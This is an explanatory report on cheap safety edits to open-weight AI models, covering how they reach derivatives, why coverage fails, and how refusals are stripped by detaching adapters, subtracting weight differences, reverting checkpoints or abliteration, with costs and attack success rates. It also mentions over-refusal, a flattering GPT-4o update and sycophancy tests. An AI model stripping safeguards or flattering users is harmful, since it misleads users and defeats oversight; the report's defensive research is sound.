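# Cheap Safety Edits to Open-Weight AI Models: How They Spread, Get Lost and Get Stripped

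## Open models and safety edits made after release

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights, the numbers it learned in training, are available for anyone to download, run and change. Examples include Kimi from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, GLM from its rival Z.ai, and Amazon's Ergo. A closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude, stays on servers its developer controls, and customers use it through an app or a programming interface. Many people loosely call open-weight models "open source". The formal definition of open source requires a model's data recipe, which none of the sixteen notable releases in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) included.

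Most developers train their models to refuse at least some dangerous requests before releasing them. After release, other people can strengthen, weaken or remove that behaviour, often for very little money. A safety edit is a change to a released model's weights that aims to add, restore or strengthen a safety property, meaning a measurable behaviour that limits harm. The edit protects only the copies that someone applies it to, and a similar change to the weights can undo it.

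### Weights, checkpoints and refusal

A language model converts text into numbers, runs them through many layers of arithmetic, and produces a probability for every possible next fragment of text. The weights are the numbers that this arithmetic multiplies by, and a small model has a few billion of them. A behaviour such as refusing to explain how to make a poison comes from a great many weights acting together, not from a rule held in any single weight. Training adjusts the weights little by little, and from time to time the developer saves the complete set as a checkpoint. Two checkpoints of the same model can have the same design and still behave very differently.

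Training has two main stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict text from an enormous collection, which produces a base model. In post-training, the developer trains the base model further on examples and graded attempts, so that it follows instructions, writes usable code and so on. Safety post-training is the part of this stage that teaches the model to decline harmful requests. Post-training can change a model a great deal. Z.ai says on the download page for GLM-5.3, released in August 2026, that the model has the same base as GLM-5.2 and that every improvement came from post-training, including scores more than twice as high on tests of exploiting software flaws.

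Refusal is one of several safeguards a developer can use. For GLM-5.3, Baptista and Chen of Reuters reported three: systems that screen risky requests, systems that monitor the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks. Screening and monitoring run in separate software, so anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without them. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* likewise notes that monitoring, classifiers (programs that flag harmful text) and user bans all require control over access. Refusal training is included in the download, but anyone who has the weights can often reverse it easily.

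### Hosted models and downloaded ones

The developer of a hosted model keeps its checkpoints on machines it controls. If it replaces one checkpoint with another, every customer's next request goes to the new one. Customers don't have to do anything and may not notice the change.

In an extreme case, the US government ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both off for every customer to be sure of complying, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). On 30 June, the company announced that the Commerce Department had lifted the controls and that access would start to return the next day (quoted in Willison, 2026).

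A developer cannot update a model that someone has already downloaded, because the file sits on the user's own disk and works without a network connection. The developer can delete the original from its hosting site, publish a better checkpoint and urge people to switch, but each existing copy stays the same until its owner changes or replaces it. AISI describes this loss of control at release as permanent, but also lists it among the benefits of open weights, because users get a dependable base that no provider can alter or retire. A hospital that has spent months testing a model, for example, does not want it to change overnight. Automatic updates would therefore take away the stability that led many users to choose open-weight models.

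Safety work done before an open model's release therefore matters a lot. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safety controls. Any improvements the company made after release would reach only people who downloaded the updated version.

### From the developer to a laptop

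After a developer releases a model, other people usually change it in a few standard ways before it reaches the final user. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples, and full fine-tuning can alter every weight. An adapter is a small, separate file of weight changes that a user can attach to a model or remove. According to the comparison in *Position* (Youssef, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), the most common type of adapter adds about one per cent to the model's size and leaves the original weights unchanged. Quantization compresses a model by storing each weight with fewer bits, which introduces some rounding but lets the model run on smaller machines. Merging combines the weights of two or more models, in the simplest case by averaging them. Each of these methods produces a derivative of the original model.

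People publish derivatives on hubs, which are sites that host models for download. Hugging Face is the best known. Youssef and colleagues point out that anyone can upload a changed model and claim to have improved it in some way, sometimes under a name close to the original's, and that nobody verifies the claim.

Heron is an imaginary model with eight billion weights, which fill 16 gigabytes at 16 bits each. In February its developer puts it on a hub. A small firm fine-tunes it on questions about Dutch tax law and uploads the result as Heron-Tax. A redistributor, an account that repackages other people's models, compresses Heron-Tax to four bits per weight, or roughly four gigabytes. In March an accountant finds that file through a chat application and installs it on a laptop.

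In April researchers discover that Heron gives dangerous advice about combining medicines. The developer makes a safety edit within a week. It publishes the corrected checkpoint and the weight difference, which is the edited weights minus the original ones. Anyone can add this difference to the original weights to get the corrected model, or subtract it from the corrected weights to bring the flaw back.

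Four things must now happen before the accountant benefits from the edit. The tax firm must hear of it, and then either add the weight difference to Heron-Tax, whose weights have changed since February, or repeat its fine-tuning on the corrected checkpoint. The redistributor must compress the new version, and the rounding may weaken the edit. The chat application must offer the new file. Finally, the accountant must download four gigabytes to replace a model that seemed to work well. If each step had an independent 70% chance of happening, about a quarter of such laptops would end up with the edit. These figures are invented, but they show how most copies can still be left unprotected when everyone in the chain is fairly diligent.

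### Four meanings of a stable safety property

Calling Heron's edit "stable" could mean any of four things, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

To test a claim that an edit withstands deliberate removal, an evaluator gives a skilled person the weights, a budget and the goal of getting harmful answers, then records the harmful-compliance rate, the share of harmful test requests that the model answers. The result holds only for that budget and skill level. Resistance to removal also differs from resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round refusal. The US standards agency NIST (2026) judged GLM-5.2 potentially more robust against jailbreaks than the other Chinese open-weight models it had evaluated, but added that people who host such a model themselves can still circumvent the safeguards.

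A weaker claim is that the edit survives ordinary modification by people who aren't trying to remove it, such as the tax firm and the redistributor. Even this claim can fail. *Should We Really Edit Language Models?* (2024) found that a few dozen edits were enough to weaken the safety of aligned models with most of the editing methods it tested. An edit that withstands every attack up to a certain size also withstands routine changes of that size, because an attacker can use ordinary fine-tuning too. But surviving a tax fine-tune is no evidence that the edit would survive a deliberate attempt to remove it.

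Stability can also mean that the edit reaches the copies in use. Coverage is the share of those copies that carry the edit, and it depends on people and distribution as much as on the weights. Even an edit that nobody could remove would not help users if they never downloaded it from the developer's page. A count weighted by use is usually a better measure of coverage than a count of copies, since one copy on a busy server may answer more questions in a day than a thousand forgotten downloads do in a year.

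Finally, the word can mean that somebody can check whether the edit is present, since without a check coverage can only be guessed. The accountant sees a file name in a menu, but uploaders to a hub can name files whatever they like. Better evidence would come from provenance, the record of which model a copy came from and what was changed, or from tests of the model's weights and answers.

### Accidental harm and deliberate misuse

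How much each kind of stability matters depends on the harm. Suppose the accountant has a headache and asks the tax model which old prescription pills can be taken together. The accountant means no harm, but an unprotected copy might give a dangerous answer, and the total damage grows with the number of unprotected copies. If 100,000 copies of Heron are in use and coverage rises from 50 to 90 per cent, the number of unprotected copies falls from 50,000 to 10,000. If use is spread evenly across copies, accidents of the type the edit prevents fall by four fifths. A determined person could still undo the edit in an afternoon, but that doesn't affect this calculation because these users never try.

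A person who wants help with a crime looks for a copy that will give it. At 99.9 per cent coverage, 100 of the 100,000 copies still lack the edit, and the person needs to find only one. Such copies are easy to find in practice. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, reports that Hugging Face already hosts thousands of stripped models, which are derivatives whose refusal behaviour someone removed on purpose. The Combating Terrorism Center at West Point published pilot results from a terrorism benchmark in which such models had almost no guardrails left. Deliberate misuse therefore depends on the worst copy that is easy to find, rather than on the average copy, which determines accidental harm.

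The common objection that safety edits are pointless because anyone can remove them is sound for determined misuse but not for accidents. The edits can also prevent some deliberate misuse. A lot of misuse is lazy or impulsive, and a person who wouldn't look for a stripped model may still be stopped by the safety edits in the one that came with an app. The danger of a stripped copy is also limited by the abilities of the underlying model, so an old, weak one adds little to what a search engine offers. Someone with enough skill doesn't need a ready-made stripped copy.

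### How capable open-weight models are in late 2026

The worst available copy matters more as open-weight models improve, and these models now trail the best public closed models by months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each open-weight model's lag as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first reached its score on a common index of benchmarks. On 3 December 2026 the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, against 368 for Claude Fable 5.2. A closed model had first reached Kimi's score 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. The lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears; Kimi's was 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November. The true lag is probably larger, since companies may have had stronger models in private.

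The estimated gap between open and closed models is somewhat longer for hacking. In July, AISI found that the Chinese models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed like closed models from four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported that in October the research group Epoch AI put the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind. The two groups used different tests, so their figures do not show that the gap widened over the summer.

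The cyberattack abilities reported for open models grew quickly between July and September 2026. In July, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) recorded no case in 41 tasks where Kimi K3 achieved the most serious outcome, being able to run any code it chose on the target. The best models achieved this in 20 tasks on average. By September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, judged that GLM-5.3 could build complete working attacks on its own. They work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, but an outside test points the same way. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) had GLM-5.3 study security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet shipped. The model turned them into working attacks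 on six recent releases, for about $1,000 each.

Some of these models were released with little safety behaviour to strip. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking and dual-use biology tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI set it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated attempts. A safety edit made after release would have to add refusals that the developer never firmly trained into such models.

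The largest open-weight models need far more memory than the accountant's laptop has, and most people who use them rent servers or pay a hosting company. But Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the best performance of any model within a year.

Refusals can also hinder defenders, who use the same models. Hall reports in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* that Hugging Face's investigators turned to a Chinese open-weight model after an experimental OpenAI model broke into the company in the summer of 2026. They did so because the commercial American models had refused to analyse some of the malicious code. A safety edit that made every copy of the open model refuse such code would have blocked that analysis too.

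## How a safety edit is made and what it costs

Heron's developer could make its April correction in several ways. Depending on the method, the resulting file could be as large as the model itself, 16 gigabytes, or small enough to email. The methods also differ in what data they need, whether they require training the model, and how well the edit carries over to derivatives such as Heron-Tax. Computing costs for some methods are now trivial. Finding out what else the edit changed costs much more, and has to be done again for every derivative.

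### Kinds of edit and their file sizes

Most of a language model's weights sit in matrices, rectangular grids of numbers. An edit changes a matrix W into W' = W + D, where D is the weight difference for that matrix. The most direct way to get D is further training. The developer collects questions about combining medicines, pairs each with a safe answer and fine-tunes Heron on the pairs. With full fine-tuning, D has as many entries as W, and the complete difference fills another 16 gigabytes. Training also needs several times as much memory as running the model, because the machine must store a continually updated correction for every weight.

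D can come from a different model than the one that receives it. RESTA, a method from 2024, starts with an aligned model A and a deliberately unsafe copy of it, U. The difference A − U should contain mostly safety behaviour, and anyone can add a fraction of it to a model T derived from the same base: T' = T + g(A − U), where g sets the strength. Heron's developer could prepare one such difference, in a file as large as the model, and offer it to the tax firm, which would not have to repeat its fine-tuning.

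A low-rank adapter makes the file smaller by restricting D to a product BA, where B is a tall, narrow matrix and A is a short, wide one. The width of B is the rank of the adapter. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, a full D has 16.8 million entries. An adapter of rank 16 needs only 131,072 numbers, or 0.8 per cent as many, and one of rank one needs 8,192. Training adjusts only A and B and leaves W fixed, which saves a lot of memory. The restriction is severe at rank one, where the edit can only add varying amounts of a single fixed pattern to the layer's output.

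A small file can change many weights. Multiplying a column of numbers by a row fills the whole grid, so those 8,192 numbers can alter all 16.8 million entries. Skianis and Likas (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, trained a rank-one edit with about 5,800 adjustable numbers that changed 4,358,143 of a model's 494 million weights.

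A sparse patch instead changes few weights and lists each one's position and new value. The hard part is working out which weights to change. *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (Takehi, Teoh and colleagues, 2026) describes an edit to a model with 0.8 billion weights. The edit changed 130,188 of them, by the count in Nathan Barry's *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?* (2026). At four bytes per position and two per value, the patch takes about 0.8 megabytes. The whole model takes 1.6 gigabytes, roughly two thousand times as much.

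Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025), in *Patching LLMs Like Software*, leave the model's weights unchanged and add a patch to its input. A model converts each fragment of text into a vector, a list of numbers, before processing it. The patch is a learned prefix of 50 vectors that the software places before the user's text. For Meta's Llama-2-7B, whose vectors each have 4,096 entries, the prefix contains 204,800 numbers. It takes up about 0.4 megabytes, or 0.003 per cent of the model's size.

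Training the prefix takes two stages. In the first, the patched model learns to imitate answers from a safer reference model. In the second, it learns from pairs of answers to prefer the safer model's answer over its own original answer. A filter discards pairs in which both answers are about equally safe or the preferred one is still unsafe. The first stage alone kept the text fluent but improved safety only a little, while the second alone improved safety but damaged the text. The method needs the safer model's answers but not its weights, so a company could use that model to correct another without releasing the safer one.

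In tests on toxic language, the learned prefix cut toxicity substantially, while a written instruction to generate safe responses helped only slightly. On gender bias, the prefix did nearly as well as a model that had gone through full debiasing. Arif and colleagues report safety gains comparable to those of adapters about 200 times larger. The prefix leaves the weights unchanged, so it is not strictly a safety edit, and any program that leaves it out runs the original model.

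With any of the smaller formats, the accountant could avoid the four-gigabyte download if the chat application could attach the smaller file to a compressed derivative model. The tax firm, the redistributor and the application's makers would still have to act, unless somebody built a way to bypass them.

### The Safety Direction Adapter

The most useful edit for a hub full of derivative models would be one that somebody could make once and attach to all of them. Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, tested such an edit in November 2026 at Japan's National Institute of Information and Communications Technology. The edit relies on an earlier finding that a model's internal state differs in a fairly consistent way between harmful and harmless requests.

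They first feed the aligned base model roughly 4,000 harmful prompts and 2,000 harmless ones and record its internal state, a vector, after each. They average the vectors in each group, subtract the harmless average from the harmful one and scale the result to length one. This gives a safety direction, v. In the version they emphasise, each layer has its own v.

The edit adds D = λv(vᵀW) to each matrix W that they patch. This amplifies the part of the layer's output that already lies along v. The term vᵀW measures how much the matrix writes along v, multiplying by v turns that measurement into a matrix of rank one, and λ sets the strength. At λ = 0.2, which they used on the smallest models, the part of the output along v grows by a fifth and the part at right angles to v stays the same. If v were the first axis of a two-dimensional space, an output of (5, 3) would become (6, 3).

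The edit requires no training, only running the prompts through the model without generating answers. The calculation takes one to two minutes on a single V100, a data-centre chip from 2017. The result is a standard adapter that an operator can attach to any derivative of the same base model and later remove. An earlier method that Han and Takahashi cite also needs little data, but it has to briefly fine-tune each derivative separately on a single safety example.

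They tested the adapter on two families of small models, built on Meta's Llama-3.2-1B and Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B. The fifteen benchmarks produce four scores from 0 to 100, where higher is better. The safety score is 100 minus the percentage of general harmful requests that the model complies with, and the cyber score is the same measure for hacking-related requests. The third score is the percentage of harmless requests that the model accepts, and the fourth measures knowledge and reasoning.

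The edit raised the mean safety score of eight Llama derivatives by about 8.5 points, to slightly above that of the aligned base. The derivatives answered about 49 per cent of harmful test requests before the edit and 41 per cent after it. This is a real improvement for two minutes' work, but most of the problem remains. The aligned base itself answered 44 per cent, so these very small models had little safety behaviour to restore.

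Han and Takahashi also ran two rival methods, RESTA and SafetyLock, on the same eight derivatives. SafetyLock pushes the model's internal states in a safer direction while the model runs and leaves the weights unchanged.

| | Safety | Cyber | Harmless requests accepted | General ability | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned base | 55.8 | 61.0 | 27.4 | 16.9 | 40.2 |
| Derivatives, no edit | 50.9 | 56.1 | 30.0 | 7.3 | 36.1 |
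| With SafetyLock | 56.6 | 60.7 | 16.2 | 1.1 | 33.6 |
| With RESTA | 56.7 | 58.4 | 31.6 | 6.8 | 38.4 |
| With Safety Direction Adapter | 59.3 | 59.1 | 27.9 | 7.3 | 38.4 |

SafetyLock made the models safer, but it also made them refuse far more harmless requests. RESTA tied with the new adapter on average. It improved safety less but slightly reduced needless refusals, which may be the better tradeoff for a consumer product. The low figures for harmless requests are less alarming than they look, because these benchmarks use innocent questions that sound suspicious, and every model ran with an instruction to refuse anything unsafe.

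SafetyLock's developers had reported a far larger effect, with harmful responses falling from about 60 per cent to below one per cent. They had measured it on models they had fine-tuned on toxic data themselves, whereas the eight Llama derivatives came from a public hub and had been made by other people using various methods. Han and Takahashi also kept SafetyLock at one fixed strength, and tuning might have improved its results. Still, SafetyLock's gain was 59 points on its developers' own models and 6 points on public ones, which is a reason to be wary of any method tested only on models its developers made.

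The trade-offs were larger on the four Qwen derivatives. The recommended version of the adapter raised safety by 3.5 points and cyber by 9.0, but lowered the share of harmless requests accepted by 1.9 points. A version that applied a single direction throughout the model, as earlier research had done, raised cyber by 26.8 points. It also cut the share of harmless requests accepted from 26 per cent to under 5 per cent, and general ability from 22.0 to 9.2. Its four-part average still rose by 1.1 points, so someone reading only the average would have counted a nearly useless model as an improvement.

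Larger models had the same problem. On derivatives of Qwen3.5-27B, the adapter raised safety scores by 5.6 points but lowered scores on harmless requests by 7.6 and on general ability by 2.5, so the overall average fell slightly. On Llama-3.1-8B, which is the same size as Heron, safety rose by only 1.3 points.

The exact sizes of these gains are uncertain. Three language models judged the answers by majority vote, and all three agreed on only 22.4 per cent of them. With only one judge, the small models' average safety gain could become a loss, so Han and Takahashi treat the size of each gain as a rough guide. They also built and tested the direction with different prompts from the same benchmarks, so the results show that the edit works on new questions of a familiar kind but are weaker evidence that it works on unfamiliar kinds.

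The test prompts were fixed in advance. Han and Takahashi do not claim that the adapter withstands adaptive attacks, in which someone tailors prompts to the patched model, and they do not address attackers who hold the weights. The adapter is meant for organisations that serve a model to others and want it to behave better. Anyone running an open-weight model on a laptop has the weights and can detach the adapter, though it can still reduce accidents among people who leave it attached.

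### Language models that write weight changes

People designed the recipes for the edits above. In November 2026, Takehi and colleagues at MIT reported that a general-purpose language model could choose weight changes on its own, which they call weight-space programming. They gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the weights of Qwen3.5-0.8B and asked it to make the small model better at mathematics without training it. Astra could run the small model up to 50 times, each time on a batch of practice problems or texts.

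The small model often gets stuck repeating the same lines until it runs out of space. Astra wrote four pairs of short texts, each with a productive piece of reasoning and a looping version of it. It compared the model's internal states on the two kinds of text and found a direction associated with looping. It then changed 0.016 per cent of the weights, all in two layers, to push the model away from that direction. The share of correct answers on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, rose from 7.9 to 48.1 per cent.

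This was a gain in capability, not safety. The edit also uncovered an ability the small model already had, rather than adding a new one. *Weight-Space Programming* (Maier, 2026), a review of the evidence, points to a comparison that Takehi and colleagues ran on Gemma 3 270M, a small Google model that rarely loops. Astra raised that model's score only from 6.8 to 7.7 per cent at best. Something similar probably applies to refusals. A small edit can strengthen a refusal that a model learned in training but now fails to use, but there may be little to strengthen in a model such as GLM-5.2, which refused none of SaferAI's test tasks.

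Maier also notes that each budget was tested only once, so it is unknown how much a second run would differ. With 25 runs of the small model instead of 50, Astra reached only 14.1 per cent. In the one experiment that touched on a safety concern, Astra had to identify which of two models was sycophantic, meaning that it told users what they wanted to hear. It failed all four attempts using the weights alone, but chose correctly for all three pairs when it could see some of the models' internal activity.

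The looping repair could also be made without a language model. Barry found from the logs that Astra spent about eight of its ten hours choosing which weights to change and by how much. He replaced that search with a linear program, a standard method for finding the best solution under constraints. The constraints required the edit to push looping text away from the bad direction while barely moving productive text. Each solution took about a minute on a graphics chip. The resulting edit changed 16,291 weights, an eighth as many as Astra's, and scored 51.7 per cent on MATH-500, compared with 50.9 per cent for Astra's edit in the same test. When a simple repetition detector chose the direction and the linear program chose the weights, the score was 47.8 per cent.

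Every change in Astra's edit is a multiple of one direction, so the file could be much smaller than 0.8 megabytes. It would only need to store the direction's 1,024 numbers, plus a multiplier and a position for each of the 128 columns the edit changes, which would take less than three kilobytes.

Other researchers soon tested whether language models could do this reliably. In *WeightBench*, Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi (2026) gave five models 42 tasks in reading, repairing, writing and compressing neural networks. A repair's score falls if the edit damages other abilities, by a fifth for a ten-point drop. On the thirteen repair tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.40 out of 1. GPT-6.1-sol scored 0.57, but on only nine of them. Some of these tasks involved small game-like controllers, and the results on language models were worse. Marasini and colleagues conclude that agents "cannot yet patch language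 models".

Four of their tasks involved reasoning loops, the same type of fault that Astra repaired. Only two of the four models that attempted these tasks ever scored above zero, Opus on three tasks and Claude Sonnet 5.5 on one. These results are compatible with Astra's success because the conditions were different. Marasini and colleagues did not test Astra, and they set a much stricter limit on how often an agent could run the network it was editing. They also gave zero to any run that their automatic audit flagged, without waiting for a person to review it, so the true scores may be higher. Together, the results suggest that a frontier model can sometimes write a good repair if it can test its ideas, but not reliably enough to depend on.

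Skianis and Likas had more success with narrower tasks. They asked four frontier models to edit a small model so that it would give antonyms, capital cities, past tenses and the like without examples in the prompt. Finished edits by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 reached 88.5 per cent accuracy, level with ordinary fine-tuning on the same sixteen examples. These edits typically changed about 8,500 weights. But when the researchers put the same questions in a different format, accuracy fell to 13 per cent. When they told the editing models in advance that the edits would be tested on four wordings, average accuracy across those wordings rose from 32 to 78 per cent, and the typical edit grew to 8.7 million weights.

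These were word tasks, but safety edits could have the same problem. Heron's developer might produce a tiny patch that catches every medicine question on its test list but misses the accountant's, because the accountant writes "can I take these two together" where the list has "is it safe to combine". An edit that covers many wordings may have to be larger.

Two further studies compared language models with fixed scripts. Bolla, Upadhayula and colleagues (2026), in *Can an LLM Repair a Language Model in Weight Space*, planted faults in five small language models. For one complicated fault, the average score rose from 24.89 to 71.25 per cent whether a language model or a script chose among the available repairs. Li, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does a Weight-Editing Agent Help?*, gave working image-recognition models the kinds of faults that can arise when someone moves a model to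 a new system. An AI agent repaired 123 of 162 faulty models and altered none of the 21 healthy ones. A script written with knowledge of the faults did almost as well on the faults it covered. But on five types of fault that were new to both, the agent repaired all 15 cases and the script repaired only 4.

The agent's advantage, then, was in diagnosing the problem. For a known problem, such as a refusal that has grown weak, a fixed recipe like the one-direction adapter will probably be cheaper and more predictable. A good recipe can also be shared as a program instead of a list of weight changes. *WeightCode* (2026) describes saved editing programs that calculate a new edit for each network in a few minutes, with no further calls to a language model. Its results also cover only capability, but the approach would suit the tax firm, whose weights no longer match the ones Heron's developer corrected.

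### Testing each derivative

An edit that makes a model refuse more will usually make it refuse some things it should answer. *Do We Really Need an LLM for Weight-Space Programming?* (2026) gives an example of a permanent edit, made without training, to Qwen3-4B, which was already well aligned. The edit raised refusals of unsafe prompts on the XSTest benchmark from 77 to 84 per cent, and false refusals of safe prompts from 5.2 to 9.6 per cent. XSTest has 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones, so the model refused 14 more unsafe prompts and 11 more safe ones. Whether the edit is worthwhile depends on who uses the model. Most real users ask far more innocent questions than dangerous ones, so for them the added false refusals would outnumber the added correct ones.

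Results on one derivative are a poor guide to the next. The same adapter raised the four-part average of one of Han and Takahashi's eight Llama derivatives by 6.5 points and lowered that of three others by 1.1 to 2.0. One of those three, the Russian-language model Vikhr, went from a 1.8-point loss to a 0.5-point gain when Han and Takahashi calculated the direction from a different set of harmless prompts. On a Qwen derivative, the same change turned a 4.2-point loss on harmless requests into a 4.5-point gain, but reduced the safety gain from 4.6 points to 1.6.

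They found no way to predict from the weights whether the adapter would work on a derivative. How far a derivative's refusal direction had turned away from the base model's was a poor guide, since the derivative that gained 6.5 points had turned a long way and another that had barely turned gained 0.1. The safety notes that uploaders write on a model's download page also predicted little. Small edits can also have side effects, since Skianis and Likas found that some edits of 4,478 weights interfered with unrelated tasks.

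The remaining work is measuring the edit's effect. In Han and Takahashi's set-up, testing one derivative with and without the adapter requires generating answers to about 5,000 prompts twice and having three judges read each answer. Testing a hundred derivatives therefore requires a million answers and three million judgements, while the edit itself still takes two minutes to calculate. Smaller tests take less work but miss small changes. An evaluator needs about 1,800 harmless prompts to measure a false-refusal rate of around five per cent to within one percentage point either way.

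Machines can do most of this work, and its price will fall as computing gets cheaper. Deciding what to test is the expensive part. The tax firm needs to know whether the edited model still answers questions about undeclared income, which an overcautious model might mistake for requests to help with evasion. A security company needs to know whether its derivative will still analyse malicious code. Standard benchmarks cover neither case well, so someone who knows the field has to write the questions and check the answers.

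Han and Takahashi advise operators to measure a patched model's safety, and preferably all four scores, before releasing it for any sensitive use. They accept attaching the adapter untested only where the stakes are low, or as a stopgap until an audit. A volunteer who redistributes several hundred models and has no budget for audits would have to choose between an untested edit and none.

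## How a safety edit is deliberately reversed

Heron's developer published its correction in April. Someone who wants a copy of Heron without the correction has several options, some of which require no technical skill.

### The routes and what they cost

If the correction is an adapter, the person can detach it. If it is a weight difference, they can subtract it from the edited weights, which takes a short program and a few minutes on an ordinary computer. They can also go back to the February checkpoint if they kept a copy or can find one online.

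All of these options restore Heron as it was in February, including the refusals its developer had trained into it before release. To remove those as well, a person must change the weights, either by fine-tuning the model to comply or by editing the weights directly without any training, which users call abliteration. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) reports that direct editing takes one graphics chip and a few hundred prompts. It can remove nearly all refusals. In Young's tests, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, published in August 2026, refused 89.9 per cent of 972 harmful prompts. A stripped copy that somebody had made public refused 1.4 per cent, with almost no change in general ability.

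| Route | What the person needs | Skill | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detach the adapter | A copy that keeps the adapter as a separate file | Almost none | Seconds |
| Subtract the weight difference | The edited weights and the difference | Basic programming | Minutes |
| Return to the old checkpoint | A saved copy or a working link | Almost none | A download at most |
| Remove refusal from the weights | The edited weights and a graphics chip | Some, though automated tools have reduced it | Minutes to hours |

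Once one person has removed the refusals and uploaded the result, everyone else needs only a download.

### Why the old checkpoint matters so much

An attacker will normally take the cheapest route, so the cost of reversing an edit is the minimum of the costs of all the routes that are open:

C = min(C_detach, C_subtract, C_old, C_remove)

Suppose a better edit increases the work needed to remove refusal from an hour to a year. If the old checkpoint is still on a hub, people can avoid that work by downloading it, and anyone who kept the file doesn't even need to do that.

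Users can avoid any safety edit issued after release by running the unedited checkpoint, which is already public and which the developer cannot recall. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that people download from Hugging Face more than three million times a month. OpenAI cannot withdraw this model the way it withdrew an update to its hosted model GPT-4o in April 2025, after outside evaluators found that the update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm.

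When a developer makes the edit before release, nobody outside the company has the unedited weights, so an attacker has to remove the model's refusals. Developers sometimes weaken this protection by also publishing the base model, which has not gone through safety post-training. A base model follows instructions poorly, but someone can fine-tune it on harmless instructions without teaching it to refuse.

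An old checkpoint is also a poor substitute if the new one is much more capable. Someone who goes back from GLM-5.3 to GLM-5.2 avoids any safety training Z.ai added to the newer model, but loses its much greater skill at exploiting software flaws. A developer can release safety edits together with capability improvements, so that ordinary users have a reason to update and attackers must either accept a weaker model or strip the edits from the new one.

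### A decoy against refusal removal

*Decoy Direction Optimization* (Muhamed, Diab and Smith, 2026) reports the main test of a cheap edit built to resist removal. Han and Takahashi's adapter strengthens a signal inside the model that distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones. Standard refusal removal estimates a similar signal and erases it. The decoy edit instead leaves the model's refusal mechanism alone and makes the attacker's estimate inaccurate.

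The edit repurposes a few neurons, small units within a layer, that contribute little to the model's output. When a harmful request arrives, these neurons respond to the refusal signal by adding a much larger signal at right angles to it. An attacker who compares harmful and harmless requests then finds mostly the added signal and erases that, so the model still refuses.

Muhamed and colleagues prove a limit on how closely such an attack can identify the refusal direction. In the simplest case, the overlap between the erased direction and the refusal direction is at most the size of the refusal part of the measured difference divided by the size of the whole difference. If the refusal part has size 2 and the decoy has size 20, the whole difference has size √(2² + 20²), or about 20.1. The overlap is then at most about 0.1, where 1 would mean the attacker had found the refusal direction exactly.

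One run uses 256 prompts and takes about two minutes on a single A100, a data-centre chip from 2020. Muhamed and colleagues tried 30 configurations for each of their main models, so a full search takes about an hour per model. They compared the result with earlier defences that retrain the model, which take one to fifteen hours per configuration on the same chip. The first three columns below give harmful-compliance rates for Meta's Llama-3-8B after different attacks, and all figures are percentages.

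| Defence | Standard removal | Automated tool | Worst adaptive case | Harmless requests accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1 | 88.7 | not reported | 94.8 |
| Decoy edit | 1.8 | 18.0 | 65 | 91.6 |
| Circuit Breakers | 1.1 | 24.0 | 75 | 95.6 |
| ReFAT | 4.4 | 85.3 | 60 | 60.4 |
| RepBend | 4.8 | 1.3 | 58 | 98.4 |

The decoy works about as well as the best retrained models against standard removal. The automated tool tries 200 different weight edits, and the table shows its most successful attempt. The decoy still prevents most harmful answers after that attempt, but RepBend does much better. Muhamed and colleagues suspect that retraining spreads refusal across many weights, which makes it harder to isolate than an edit to a few neurons.

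The adaptive attacker makes up to eight attempts, examining the model again after each one. None of the defences works well against this, but the attack does lower the model's quality. After eight attempts, the decoy-protected model scored 5.82 out of 10 for conversation, compared with 7.89 for the original Llama.

The 1.8 per cent comes from a version of the decoy edit that concentrates its strength in one signal, and the 65 per cent from a version that divides it among eight. Dividing the strength helps against attackers who erase many directions but weakens protection against simple attacks, so a developer has to guess which kind of attacker to expect. In a separate test, going from one group of decoy neurons to four raised harmful compliance after the simplest attack from 10 to 27 per cent.

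With the decoy, models complied with fewer than 10 per cent of harmful requests after standard removal, across all six model families in the main comparison and seven further models. RepBend was less consistent. With it, Mistral-7B complied with 81 per cent of harmful requests after removal, compared with none with the decoy. The comparison somewhat favours the decoy because Muhamed and colleagues tried only three to five configurations of each rival method on these other models.

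### When the attacker lacks the original

These tests assume that the attacker does not have the checkpoint from before the edit and does not fine-tune the model. The first assumption holds if a developer applies the decoy before a model's first release and keeps the unedited weights secure. It did not hold for the models in the study, all of which have public originals. The original Llama-3-8B refuses harmful requests, but an attacker can strip the refusals from it instead of from the protected copy, which brings the success rate back to 85 per cent.

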